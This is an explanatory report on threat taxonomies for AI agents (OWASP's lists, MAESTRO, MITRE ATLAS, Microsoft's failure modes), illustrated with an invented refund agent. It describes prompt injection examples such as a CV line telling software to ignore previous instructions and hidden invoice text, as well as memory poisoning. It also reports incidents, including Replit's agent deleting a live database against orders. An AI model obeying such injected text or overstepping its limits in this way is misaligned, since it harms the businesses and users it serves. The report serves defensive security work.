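# Threat taxonomies for AI agents and how they set robustness priorities

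## What is a threat taxonomy for AI agents, and what is it for?

A threat taxonomy for AI agents is a general list of the ways they can cause harm or come to harm. An AI agent is a system, usually with a large language model at its core, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools, which may let it search a database, send email, run code or move money. When security teams build or review a particular agent, they use the list to work out which threats apply to it and which defences to prioritise.

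The running example is an invented online shop. Its customer-service agent reads customers' messages and attachments, keeps a memory between sessions, and pays refunds through a tool connected to the shop's payment system. The agent also passes cases to a second agent that checks for fraud. The shop's first design carelessly puts no upper limit on the refund tool and has no employee approve individual refunds, so there are improvements to consider.

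### What an agent has that a chatbot lacks

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so when it goes wrong, a person usually has to read the answer and act on it before any damage occurs. An agent acts by itself and has more parts that can fail. OWASP, an open community of security practitioners best known for its lists of common flaws in web software, describes a reference architecture in *Agentic AI* (2025). In it, planning, memory and tools surround a model that does the reasoning.

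Most current agents plan in a loop, without a separate planner component. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, gives the model the result and prompts it again. The model therefore decides the order of steps, which in ordinary software a programmer fixes in advance. Someone who can influence the loop can change a whole course of action, whereas with a chatbot they would get one bad reply. They can also stall the agent, as in an OWASP scenario where an attacker sends an agent into endless self-analysis so that it never gets to its real work.

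An agent with lasting memory can store a false statement and act on it weeks later with a different customer, whereas a false statement made to a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations affects only that conversation. OWASP describes an attacker who repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records chartered flights as free. In another OWASP scenario, which could happen at the invented shop, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in a memory that several agents share, and the other agents then apply them.

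Tools let an AI agent act on its mistakes. An agent can do damage with a tool while staying within its permissions, as when a booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one because an attacker has tampered with the request. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A service agent may reasonably be able to read customer records and send email, but with both abilities it can leak the customer database.

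An agent uses its tools under an identity, meaning a set of accounts, keys and permissions. The refund agent can pay money out of the shop's account and its customers cannot, so anyone who can steer the agent gains that power. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with high privileges uses them for someone with low ones, without distinguishing that person's authority from its own. The keys are also worth stealing, because a thief with a long-lived access token can go straight to the payment system and bypass the conversation and any safeguards in it.

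The links to other agents come last. OWASP describes a case where one agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate the judgement and act on it. The shop's fraud checker has the same weakness if it sees only the first agent's summary, because a mistaken summary may show no signs of fraud.

How much these threats matter depends partly on how freely the agent acts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy, from a model that answers a single request (minimal risk) to one that plans, acts and learns continuously (very high risk, and hard to audit). The refund agent would be at the fourth level, for systems that pursue a goal with little oversight. These ratings are judgements, and they leave out what the agent can access. A very independent agent that can only read public web pages may well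 be safer than a less independent one with a payment tool.

### Prompt injection

Many of the threats on these lists begin with prompt injection, which is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the software follows it. In the invented shop, a customer could attach an invoice with white text on a white background stating that a manager has already approved a full refund. Security specialists call this indirect injection, because the instruction arrives inside material that the agent fetches or receives. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation.

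The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database doesn't run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the problem: "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that a model processes. On that view, it is quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this vulnerability.

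The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes partial remedies, including software that detects injection attempts, training that teaches models to give real instructions priority, and markers that tell the model which passages are data. All of them impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. The agency advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which moves the designer's attention from the model to its permissions. If some hidden instructions will always get through, it is useful to decide how much money a refund agent can pay out when it is fooled.

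### Threat, vulnerability, risk

Security people use some everyday words in narrow senses. The definitions in the table closely follow the risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards institute. The shop and the figures are invented.

| Term | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A circumstance or event that could cause harm | A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions |
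| Vulnerability | A weakness that a threat can exploit | The model cannot reliably tell an attachment's text from the shop's instructions |
| Likelihood | The chance that the threat occurs and does damage within a stated period | Sixty such invoices arrive each year and one in ten works |
| Severity | How bad the harm is if it happens | Each success costs $200, the price of a typical order |
| Risk | Likelihood and harm taken together | 60 × 0.1 × $200 = $1,200 a year |
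| Defence | A measure that prevents a threat, makes it less likely, limits its damage or reveals it | Refunds above $100 wait for an employee |

NIST counts human mistakes, equipment or software failures, and accidents outside anyone's control as sources of threat, along with hostile attacks. In its treatment, severity also depends on context, so the same weakness in a model could be trivial in an agent that recommends films and serious in one that issues refunds.

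A common way to estimate risk is to multiply likelihood by harm, though NIST prescribes no formula and the inputs can be hard to estimate. Suppose that about once every four years, someone plants a false refund rule in the shop's memory and costs it $40,000 before anyone notices. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, far more than from the doctored invoices, so the shop should deal with false refund rules first. If the true rate is once every forty years, the expected loss drops to $1,000 a year and the order reverses. The shop has run its agent for only a few months, so it can't tell which rate is right. NIST recommends estimating the likelihood of accidents from historical evidence and other data, but for attackers it recommends judging their intent, capability and targets, which is harder to quantify.

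### A list and a model of one system

A threat taxonomy is general, while a threat model analyzes one system. People usually explain threat models through four questions that, according to Tufts University, Adam Shostack first set out in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. In 2020, a group of practitioners and researchers that included Shostack adopted the questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short public statement of good practice.

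The first question is "What are we working on?" The shop can answer it with a diagram that shows the inbox, the memory store, the refund tool, the payment account and the fraud checker, and marks each place where text from outsiders comes in. A taxonomy is meant to help with the second question, "What can go wrong?" The shop's engineers would think of fake invoices without help, but they might well miss a customer who spends a month teaching the agent a false rule. A taxonomy lets them learn from other people's bad experiences. For the third question, "What are we going to do about it?", a taxonomy can suggest defences but doesn't account for the shop's budget. It can't answer the last question, "Did we do a good enough job?", which requires testing.

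OWASP's example threat model for an agent that processes expense claims includes only nine of the taxonomy's seventeen threats. In one of them, an attacker overwhelms human reviewers with thousands of trivial approval requests until they approve everything, including a fraudulent claim. That threat does not yet apply to the invented shop, because no employee approves anything. It will apply once the shop adds the sensible rule that a person must approve large refunds. A threat model therefore needs redoing when a defence is added, and a team that worked through the list only at launch would miss the new threat.

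The Manifesto group anticipated this kind of misuse. They valued finding and fixing design problems over "checkbox compliance" and warned against exaggerated attention to adversaries. A list of agent threats also leaves some things out on purpose. OWASP refers readers to its other guides for threats that are not specific to agents, so the agent taxonomy would not alert a shop to a badly protected web server. NIST's remedy for such gaps is to repeat the analysis from a different starting point. The shop would begin with what it could least bear to lose, its money or its customers' data, and work back to the events that could cause the loss.

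### Robustness and priorities

An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing what its owner intends, both when someone attacks it and when it makes its own mistakes. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that includes an example of each. In the first, Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for a GitHub code repository they controlled. GitHub was an approved site, so the assistant copied sensitive internal code there without breaking any access rule. In the second, an accounting agent fell into a loop without being attacked and made more than 15,000 calls to outside services in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

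Some defences help against both attacks and accidents. NIST notes that different sources can cause the same event, such as a server going offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, a clerical error or a power cut. A daily ceiling on refunds would limit the shop's losses whether a fraudster fooled the agent or the agent started paying everyone twice. Other defences are narrower, such as scanning attachments for hidden text, which would not stop an agent stuck in a loop.

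No team can build every defence at once, so it has to choose an order. A threat's robustness priority is its place in that order, meaning how early the team builds, tests and pays for defences against it. The order depends on both the risk and the effort each defence takes. The shop could set a refund ceiling in an afternoon, whereas rebuilding the memory so that customers' claims can never become rules might take a month. The ceiling should probably come first even if poisoned memory is the larger risk, especially because the ceiling also limits how much money the shop can lose through poisoned memory. Once the ceiling is in place, fraudsters may switch to many small refunds. NIST calls this threat shifting, and it is one reason a ranking goes out of date.

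### Who writes the lists

Four organisations come up most often. OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes the lists of agent threats that most others cite or respond to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, hosts MAESTRO, a method for examining an agent layer by layer. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products, has published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's.

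OWASP published its first taxonomy of agent threats on 17 February 2025. Sotiropoulos and his co-writers, who help to lead the work, call it the first of its kind. On 9 December 2025 the project added a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a revised taxonomy. In May 2026 the cyber-security authorities of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance on adopting agents. According to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026), their advice includes starting with low-risk tasks and assuming that agents will behave unexpectedly until evaluation methods mature. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its older list for language-model applications, the first whose ranking the project had tested against thousands of real incidents. It also took over a standard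 for controlling agents while they run. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for people who build and defend agents, came out on 10 November.

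## How is a numbered threat list built?

OWASP's taxonomy of agent threats runs from T1 to T17, and security teams use the numbers as shorthand, so T1 means memory poisoning in any company's threat model. To build the list, OWASP's contributors drew a diagram of a typical agent, asked what an attacker could gain from each part, and kept the threats that are new to agents or that agents change.

### Drawing the agent

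OWASP's reference architecture is a diagram of an agent with its model, tools and memory. A second diagram adds more agents, sometimes with a coordinator, and the messages that pass between them. OWASP notes that developers usually build these capabilities into one program, so the boxes in the diagrams may not match separate pieces of software.

Each part then suggests its own threats. An attacker can leave a false statement in lasting memory (T1). An attacker can also misuse tools (T2), and because a tool must run under some account, tools raise problems with permissions (T3) and with stolen or faked identities (T9). If the agent writes and runs code, an attacker may get their own code running on the company's machines (T11). If people check the agent's work, an attacker can wear them down (T10).

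### Leaving things out

The contributors left general threats to OWASP's older guides, but much of the list is closely related to that material. For ten of the seventeen threats, OWASP names a related entry in its Top 10 for language-model applications and explains what agents add. For example, the older list includes runaway consumption of computing resources. This reappears as T4, resource overload, because agents make the problem worse by starting tasks themselves and setting other agents to work.

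The new list sometimes overlaps with the older one. The contributors leave out threats to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to the model, because the older list covers them. But in one of their scenarios for T2, an attacker plants misleading content in that kind of document store.

They also decided against following an established method. The best known is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat:

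- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action that nobody can prove
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers one shouldn't have

An analyst using STRIDE goes through a diagram of the system and considers six types of threat at each part. OWASP argues that such methods were designed around traditional software flaws and need extending for AI, and that a formal method can discourage newcomers. MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's layered method, extends STRIDE to agents, but it also covers the ordinary threats that OWASP wanted to leave out. OWASP still recommends that a team choose a method for analysing its own system.

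Some T-numbers would be easy to place under STRIDE. T9 is spoofing, T8 is repudiation, T4 is denial of service and T3 is elevation of privilege. Goal manipulation (T6) is harder to place, because a doctored invoice can make the refund agent act against the shop's interests without altering any of the shop's data or giving anyone new permissions. Information disclosure has no T-number. OWASP's scenarios include many data leaks, but as results of other threats, so a shop that cares most about its customers' records would have to look for leaks under several headings.

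### The seventeen threats

In place of a method, OWASP offers six questions that lead from a system to the threats worth considering:

1. Does the agent work out its own steps?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools or outside systems?
4. Does it rely on authentication, meaning checks on who someone is?
5. Does it need people in order to work?
6. Does it depend on several agents interacting?

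| Threat | What it attacks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | Short-term and long-term memory | 2 |
| T2 Tool misuse | Tools the agent has permission to use | 3 |
| T3 Privilege compromise | Roles and permissions | 3 |
| T4 Resource overload | Computing power, memory and outside services | 3 |
| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | Beliefs that the agent stores or passes on | 2 |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | Goals and planning | 1 |
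| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent's own reasoning, with or without an attacker | 1 |
| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Logs and records of decisions | 1 |
| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | Accounts and credentials of users and agents | 4 |
| T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | Human reviewers' attention | 5 |
| T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and code attacks | The place where the agent runs code | 3 |
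| T12 Agent communication poisoning | Messages between agents | 6 |
| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | Agents' trust in one another | 6 |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | Delegation between agents | 6 |
| T15 Human manipulation | Users' trust in the agent | 5 |
| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | The standards that connect agents and tools | 3 |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | Models, libraries and tools from outside suppliers | 3 |

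A team that takes the questions literally could miss threats. OWASP's fifth threat, in which a false belief spreads and grows, comes up only in the question about stored memory, although OWASP also describes it spreading between agents that exchange messages. A company with two agents and no lasting memory might answer "no" and never consider it. Similarly, no employee at the shop approves refunds, so an engineer might answer "no" to the question about people and skip T15, even though customers talk to the agent and may believe what it tells them.

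### What version 1.1 changed

The first edition, from February 2025, ended at T15. When OWASP revised the list in December 2025, it kept the original numbers and put the two new threats at the end, so citations of the first edition remain usable. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) still uses the first edition. It checks a test suite called ACE against 25 OWASP categories, the ten in the language-model list and the original fifteen agent threats, and reports that ACE contains at least one attack for eleven of them.

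T16 concerns the protocols agents use to communicate, mainly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which carries messages between agents. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits missing checks to have data deleted without the user's consent.

T17 covers compromised components. In one attack, someone inserted a prompt into the public code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing it to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the update to thousands of developers, but the prompt failed to run as intended.

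OWASP reversed an earlier decision when it added T17, a supply-chain threat. In the introductory discussion of version 1.1, it still declines to add such a threat because the language-model list already covers supply chains. A few pages later, it lists T17 and explains that agents call components without being asked and may run for a long time, so one bad component can do more damage. Both positions are reasonable. Whether agents change an old threat enough to justify a new number is a judgement call, and the contributors' judgement changed within a year.

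### Making the Top 10

Seventeen threats are a lot for a busy team. *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), describes the Top 10 for Agentic Applications as a way to focus on the main risks, with examples and defences that build on OWASP's earlier work. It lists the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST, the UK's NCSC, Airbus, JPMorgan and Microsoft among those consulted.

In its press release, OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and over a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments in the launch post, perhaps because they count people who only commented. A review board then examined the work. Its members included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, and specialists from Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services.

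That is a wide range of reviewers, though several of them work for companies that sell security products. OWASP states that its sponsors get no special role in governance. A bigger gap is that neither the press release nor the launch post gives a rule for choosing ten risks from the candidates, so an outsider can't repeat the selection.

Entry names were still changing late in the process. The first entry changed from "Agent Behavior Hijack" in a draft to "Agent Goal Hijack", but the press release kept a version of the old name. The new name is narrower, since an attacker could make an agent behave badly without changing its goal.

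Sotiropoulos and his co-writers presented the list as a response to real events, and the table gives the incidents they named. The middle column pairs each entry with the T-numbers that have the closest definitions, though some of those pairings are debatable.

| Top 10 entry | Closest threats | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | T6 | EchoLeak: an email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data |
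| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | T2, part of T4 | The Amazon Q attack |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9, much of T14 | None, only leaked credentials in general |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | T17 | An exploit of a tool that connects agents to GitHub |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | A web page gets the AutoGPT agent to run an attacker's script |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | Planted text in the memory of Google's Gemini alters later answers |
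| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | T12, T16 | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5, made broader | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | T15, T10 | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T13, T7 | Replit's coding agent deletes a live database |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but four have no named incident. In his slides, Sotiropoulos illustrates those four with invented cases. In the case for cascading failures, a security agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a real outage.

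The named incidents also differ in the harm reported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, treats EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. In the Replit case, a company reportedly lost live data after it had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing.

### From seventeen to ten

Several entries in the Top 10 combine two threats from the longer list. Privilege compromise and identity spoofing became ASI03, which makes sense because an attacker who steals an agent's access token gets both its identity and its permissions. ASI07 covers false messages between agents and flaws in the protocols that carry them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes ASI09 as covering both attacks that exhaust reviewers and attacks that exploit a user's trust, so it combines T10 and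 T15.

ASI10 is a less natural combination because it includes both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that go wrong by themselves, which may need different defences. ASI08 became broader than T5, which is about false information. Kumar and colleagues assign ASI08 to any fault that spreads beyond its origin, which could include a runaway series of refunds.

Three threats lost their separate entries. Three of OWASP's four scenarios for T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems, involve fooling identity checks or gaining privileges, so they fit under ASI03. In the fourth, an attacker instead floods the agents with urgent tasks. Resource overload has no obvious replacement entry. The working group behind AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, places one version of it, in which an attacker traps an agent in an endless series of expensive tool calls, under tool misuse. That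 placement would not cover an attacker who floods the agent with hard questions.

Untraceability also disappeared, which is defensible because missing logs cause harm only by stopping a company from detecting or investigating something else. Sotiropoulos's slides list logging among the defences. The AIVSS group, however, kept untraceability as one of its ten core risks. A shop that used only the Top 10 might not ask whether it could reconstruct why its agent had paid a particular refund, which it would want to know if someone complained.

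Merging also affects coverage figures. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guardrail, software that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. By its developers' count, the guardrail covers 8 of the 17 threats (47 per cent) and 6 of the 10 entries (60 per cent). Two of the eight threats, privilege compromise and identity spoofing, correspond to the single entry ASI03, and a third, resource overload, has no counterpart among the six covered entries. Coverage percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a list divides its subject. They also count a threat as covered even if the product handles only some versions of it.

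The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both of OWASP's Top 10s with turning scattered findings into categories that people can test. But it criticises the shorter agent list as narrow, hard to turn into specific defences, and lacking detail on how attacks appear in practice. Cisco was promoting its own framework, and a list of ten entries almost has to be broad. The longer T-list partly answers the criticism because it gives several scenarios for each threat.

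### Do the numbers express a ranking?

The T-numbers clearly don't. OWASP put supply chain compromise last because it added it last, and the six questions don't follow the numerical order.

It is safer to treat the ASI numbers in OWASP's Top 10 as labels than as ranks. The list's own page presents the ten together as the most critical risks and doesn't state that ASI01 is worse than ASI02 (OWASP, 2025). The launch post and the press release don't rank them either. The list is still easy to read as a ranking, partly because people expect a top ten to start with the worst, and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* calls it a ranked list.

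A comparison with AIVSS supports this reading. OWASP's guide to AIVSS explicitly lists the system's ten core risks in descending order of severity, as assessed by experts. Goal manipulation comes tenth there, while goal hijacking is ASI01 in the Top 10. If both orders were rankings, two groups in the same organisation would have put one of the most discussed threats to agents at opposite ends of their lists. The shop therefore shouldn't pay for defences against ASI01 first merely because of its number.

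### Where the Top 10 came from

OWASP's accounts link the Top 10 to the T-list. Sotiropoulos describes the Top 10 as built on existing work, and the launch post announces version 1.1 of the taxonomy as a minor update to synchronise it with the Top 10. Each list probably influenced the other. The two threats OWASP added in that update, T16 and T17, correspond to ASI07 and ASI04, so the Top 10 may well have prompted changes to the T-list.

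Several AIVSS core risks, including supply chain risk, cascading failures, and memory and context manipulation, have near matches in the Top 10, and Michael Bargury, who co-leads AIVSS, sat on the Top 10's review board. AIVSS attributes its list to analysis across industries and to threat modelling with MAESTRO. Similar wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom, especially as version 0.8 of AIVSS came out after the Top 10. The lists also differ in substance, as AIVSS has an entry for agents that interact with critical systems and the Top 10 doesn't. In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention AIVSS as an effort the Top 10 maps to, rather than as its source.

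The security vendor Precize also had an earlier list, and OWASP credits Precize among its influences. Ken Huang, who edited Precize's list, was a core contributor to the T-list and also worked on the Top 10. Given this overlap in people, the lists probably did not develop independently.

### Overlapping entries

The threats on these lists overlap. OWASP's definition of tool misuse includes agent hijacking, in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then carries out unintended actions. Its definition of goal manipulation also includes agent hijacking, as a common approach.

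OWASP's example threat model for an office assistant shows how hard it is to separate one threat from another. In its examples for T2 and T6, hidden instructions make the assistant search for sensitive data. The T2 attack sends the data out in a calendar invitation, while the T6 attack, which starts from an email, puts the data in a link for the user to click. The attacks are almost the same, and a reader could easily swap the labels. Eight of the eleven threats in the model have an example that begins with indirect prompt injection.

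One problem is that the lists mix different kinds of items. Supply chain compromise is a way into the system, goal manipulation is what an attacker does next, tool misuse is how the damage happens, and a cascading failure is how far it spreads. Untraceability is a missing safeguard. One attack can involve all five, so it can belong under all five numbers.

The launch post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues uses Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse, while version 1.1 of the taxonomy uses it as an example of supply chain compromise. Both labels fit, because an attacker altered a component, intending to turn the agent's tools against its user. Replit is an example of a rogue agent in one source and of supply chain compromise in the other. The second label is hard to defend, because OWASP blames the incident on poor separation between test and live systems, tools running without isolation, and unchecked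 prompts, none of which involves a tampered component.

Kumar and colleagues found 451 of their 487 records within the scope of the Top 10 and assigned them 964 ASI codes, an average of 2.14 each. About 78 per cent (350) received more than one code. Some of the multiple coding comes from the procedure, since written rules added codes to those a human curator had already chosen, and 175 records got their codes from rules alone. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the figures don't measure how often two people would independently agree. They do suggest that most events fall under more than one ASI number.

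OWASP's AIVSS guide says that some "repetition across entries is intentional", because real cases share causes, and common risks such as tool misuse and goal manipulation reinforce one another. OWASP also acknowledges some overlap in the T-list, for instance between misaligned behaviour and cascading hallucinations. Precize's *Agentic AI Top10 Vulnerability* was stricter about overlap. Its editors dropped an entry on hallucination because it partly overlapped with the language-model list, and planned to merge knowledge-base poisoning into memory manipulation.

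AIVSS makes a good case for overlapping entries when the goal is to find threats. An engineer who doesn't think of doctored invoices under goal manipulation may think of them under tool misuse, and finding the same problem twice does little harm. Overlap does more harm when a team adds up losses. Suppose the shop writes its expected loss of $1,200 a year from doctored invoices beside both T2 and T6. The column will then count the loss as $2,400. If the shop splits the loss evenly, the total is right, but each entry shows only $600 and could rank below an unrelated threat that costs $700, even though the invoices cost more.

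The shop can avoid this by first estimating the loss from each attack and then attaching the threat numbers. The doctored invoice would appear once, with T6 as its main label and T2 as a second. Kumar and colleagues similarly give each event one record in their registry, listing the dominant ASI code first and any others after it.

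## How do other taxonomies divide the same ground, and what do they miss?

OWASP's threats overlap partly because its lists mix ways into a system with the damage that follows. Other groups divide threats on different principles, and each would put the doctored invoice, with its hidden claim that a manager has approved a refund, in a different category.

### By layer: MAESTRO

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, set out the seven layers of MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method, and listed threats for each:

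1. Foundation models, meaning the language model itself
2. Data operations, such as databases and document stores
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits that developers build with
4. Deployment and infrastructure, the servers or cloud services the agent runs on
5. Evaluation and observability, which includes tests, logs and monitoring
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and other agents

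Huang put goal manipulation in layer 7, next to tool misuse, so the invoice would go there. That placement is debatable because the hidden text arrives with the shop's data (layer 2) and exploits a weakness in the model (layer 1), and the loss appears only when the agent pays. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, considers this spread across layers a strength of the method, because a team can trace a problem from the layer where it starts to the layer where it shows up.

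Huang listed denial of service under four layers. Different people often run the databases, the servers and the monitoring, so the repetition lets each group work through its own part. Some of Huang's entries can happen without an attacker, such as a security agent that breaks privacy rules because someone misconfigured it.

Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the first version's seven layers to ten, in three groups. A companion paper, Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), puts infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge in layers 1 to 3; agency, environment and execution in layers 4 to 7; and governance and accountability in layers 8 to 10.

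### By attack technique: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both separate tactics (an attacker's aims at each stage) from techniques (ways of achieving them). ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

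ATLAS classifies the invoice as prompt injection because that is the technique the fraudster uses. The label doesn't cover what the fraudster wants or which part of the shop's system fails. Classifying by technique suits an investigator who has to reconstruct an attack step by step. ATLAS also includes real case studies and suggested defences, though *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* notes that it doesn't provide designs for monitoring systems.

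Dividing by technique leaves out unintended harm. ATLAS includes a technique called cost harvesting, in which an attacker runs up a victim's bills. This would cover a customer who deliberately kept the refund agent busy with expensive work, but not the runaway accounting agent in Mandiant's report, even though the bill would look the same.

Lists copied from ATLAS can also go out of date. A US Defense Department guide from July 2025 matches security controls to threats taken from ATLAS. Most of these threats are older attacks on machine-learning models, and the guide has no controls for instructions hidden in web pages. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* has since scored sixteen frameworks, and ATLAS did best on attacks that exploit trust between agents.

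### By kind of failure: Microsoft

Microsoft's red team based its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, on the ways an agent can fail. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. It applied the method to existing agents and to designs it expected to see.

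The team then divided the failures into security and safety failures. Broadly, a security failure lets someone steal, alter or block something, while a safety failure harms people, whether or not anyone attacked the system. The team also separated failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse.

In 2025, Microsoft would have classified the invoice as cross-domain prompt injection, its name for indirect prompt injection. It treated this as an older failure that agents make worse. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the agent's task redirect its goal. The invoice now fits both categories, so Microsoft's taxonomy has the same overlap as OWASP's.

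Goal hijacking is one of seven categories that the team added in June 2026. All but two closely resemble threats on OWASP's list. One of the two is visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, such as text too small for a person to read. The other is disclosure of the agent's own design. For example, a customer could ask the refund agent which refunds need an employee's approval, learn that the limit is $100, and ask for $99. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers first had to extract details like this, and often asking was enough.

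The update rests on better evidence than the original, which drew on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. By 2026 the team had spent twelve months attacking agents in real use, and there was also a public record of flaws in the tools around agents, including 99 entries added in 2025 for software that uses the MCP protocol. The red team reports that its work confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't identify which. It also uses phrases such as "very high frequency" instead of counts for how often attacks worked, so a reader can't calculate how much more common one failure was than another.

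### By several labels at once

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that any single principle hides part of an attack's path. They reviewed 66 studies and grouped the threats into 32 families. Each family gets labels of three kinds:

- the surface, meaning the part of the system affected, such as memory or planning
- the boundary that the attack crosses, such as the one between a person and an agent or between two agents
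- the property that the attack violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the agent's goal

A fourth label records the arrangements of agents in which researchers have tested the threat.

For the doctored invoice, the surface is reasoning and planning. The boundary is between human and agent if the shop treats the customer as the source, or between agent and environment if it treats the file as the source. The violated properties include the integrity of the agent's goal and, once the agent pays money that nobody approved, of its authorisation. A family can have several labels of each kind, so nobody has to choose between them.

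Two experiments on teams of agents show why the extra labels are useful. In one, attackers intercepted and changed messages between agents, and in the other, researchers measured how much personal information leaked from one agent to another. Both attacks cross the boundary between agents, so a list organised by boundary would put them together. But agents arranged in a chain, each passing its work to the next, were especially vulnerable to changed messages, while chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less information. Baek and colleagues point out that the experiments also differed in other ways, including what the attacker controlled. Neither experiment shows that chains are safe or unsafe in general.

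The labels don't remove all the overlap. Theft of access tokens and the spread of poisoned memory from one agent to another each appear in two of the 32 families. The labels also don't record the order of events, so they can't show whether memory was poisoned before or after the agent changed its plan.

### The four side by side

| Taxonomy | Unit of classification | Source of evidence | Do failures without an attacker count? | Where the doctored invoice goes |
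|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO (2025 version) | Layer of the system | Huang's analysis, including gaps in six older methods | Yes, in some entries | Layer 7, goal manipulation |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Case studies of attacks | No | Prompt injection |
| Microsoft | Way of failing | Interviews and threat modelling in 2025, then a year of red teaming | Yes, especially under safety | Cross-domain prompt injection and goal hijacking |
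| Baek and colleagues | Combination of surface, boundary and property | 66 studies published from 2022 to 2026 | Only if someone caused, planted or could exploit the behaviour | Reasoning and planning, with labels for boundary and property |

The fourth column matters most for the refund agent. Suppose the agent starts paying some customers twice because it misreads the payment system's replies. ATLAS has no entry for this error, and under the rule Baek and colleagues apply to misaligned behaviour, it would count only if a customer could exploit it. Microsoft's method should catch it, because it starts from what could go wrong with each part of the system and doesn't require an attacker.

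### The same number for different threats

The same threat number can refer to different threats in different lists. *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a public MAESTRO playbook released in February 2026, takes T1 to T15 from OWASP and adds its own threats as T16 to T47, with T26 and T27 reserved. The playbook was based on OWASP's first edition, but two months before its release OWASP had assigned T16 to the abuse of protocols between agents and T17 to supply chain compromise.

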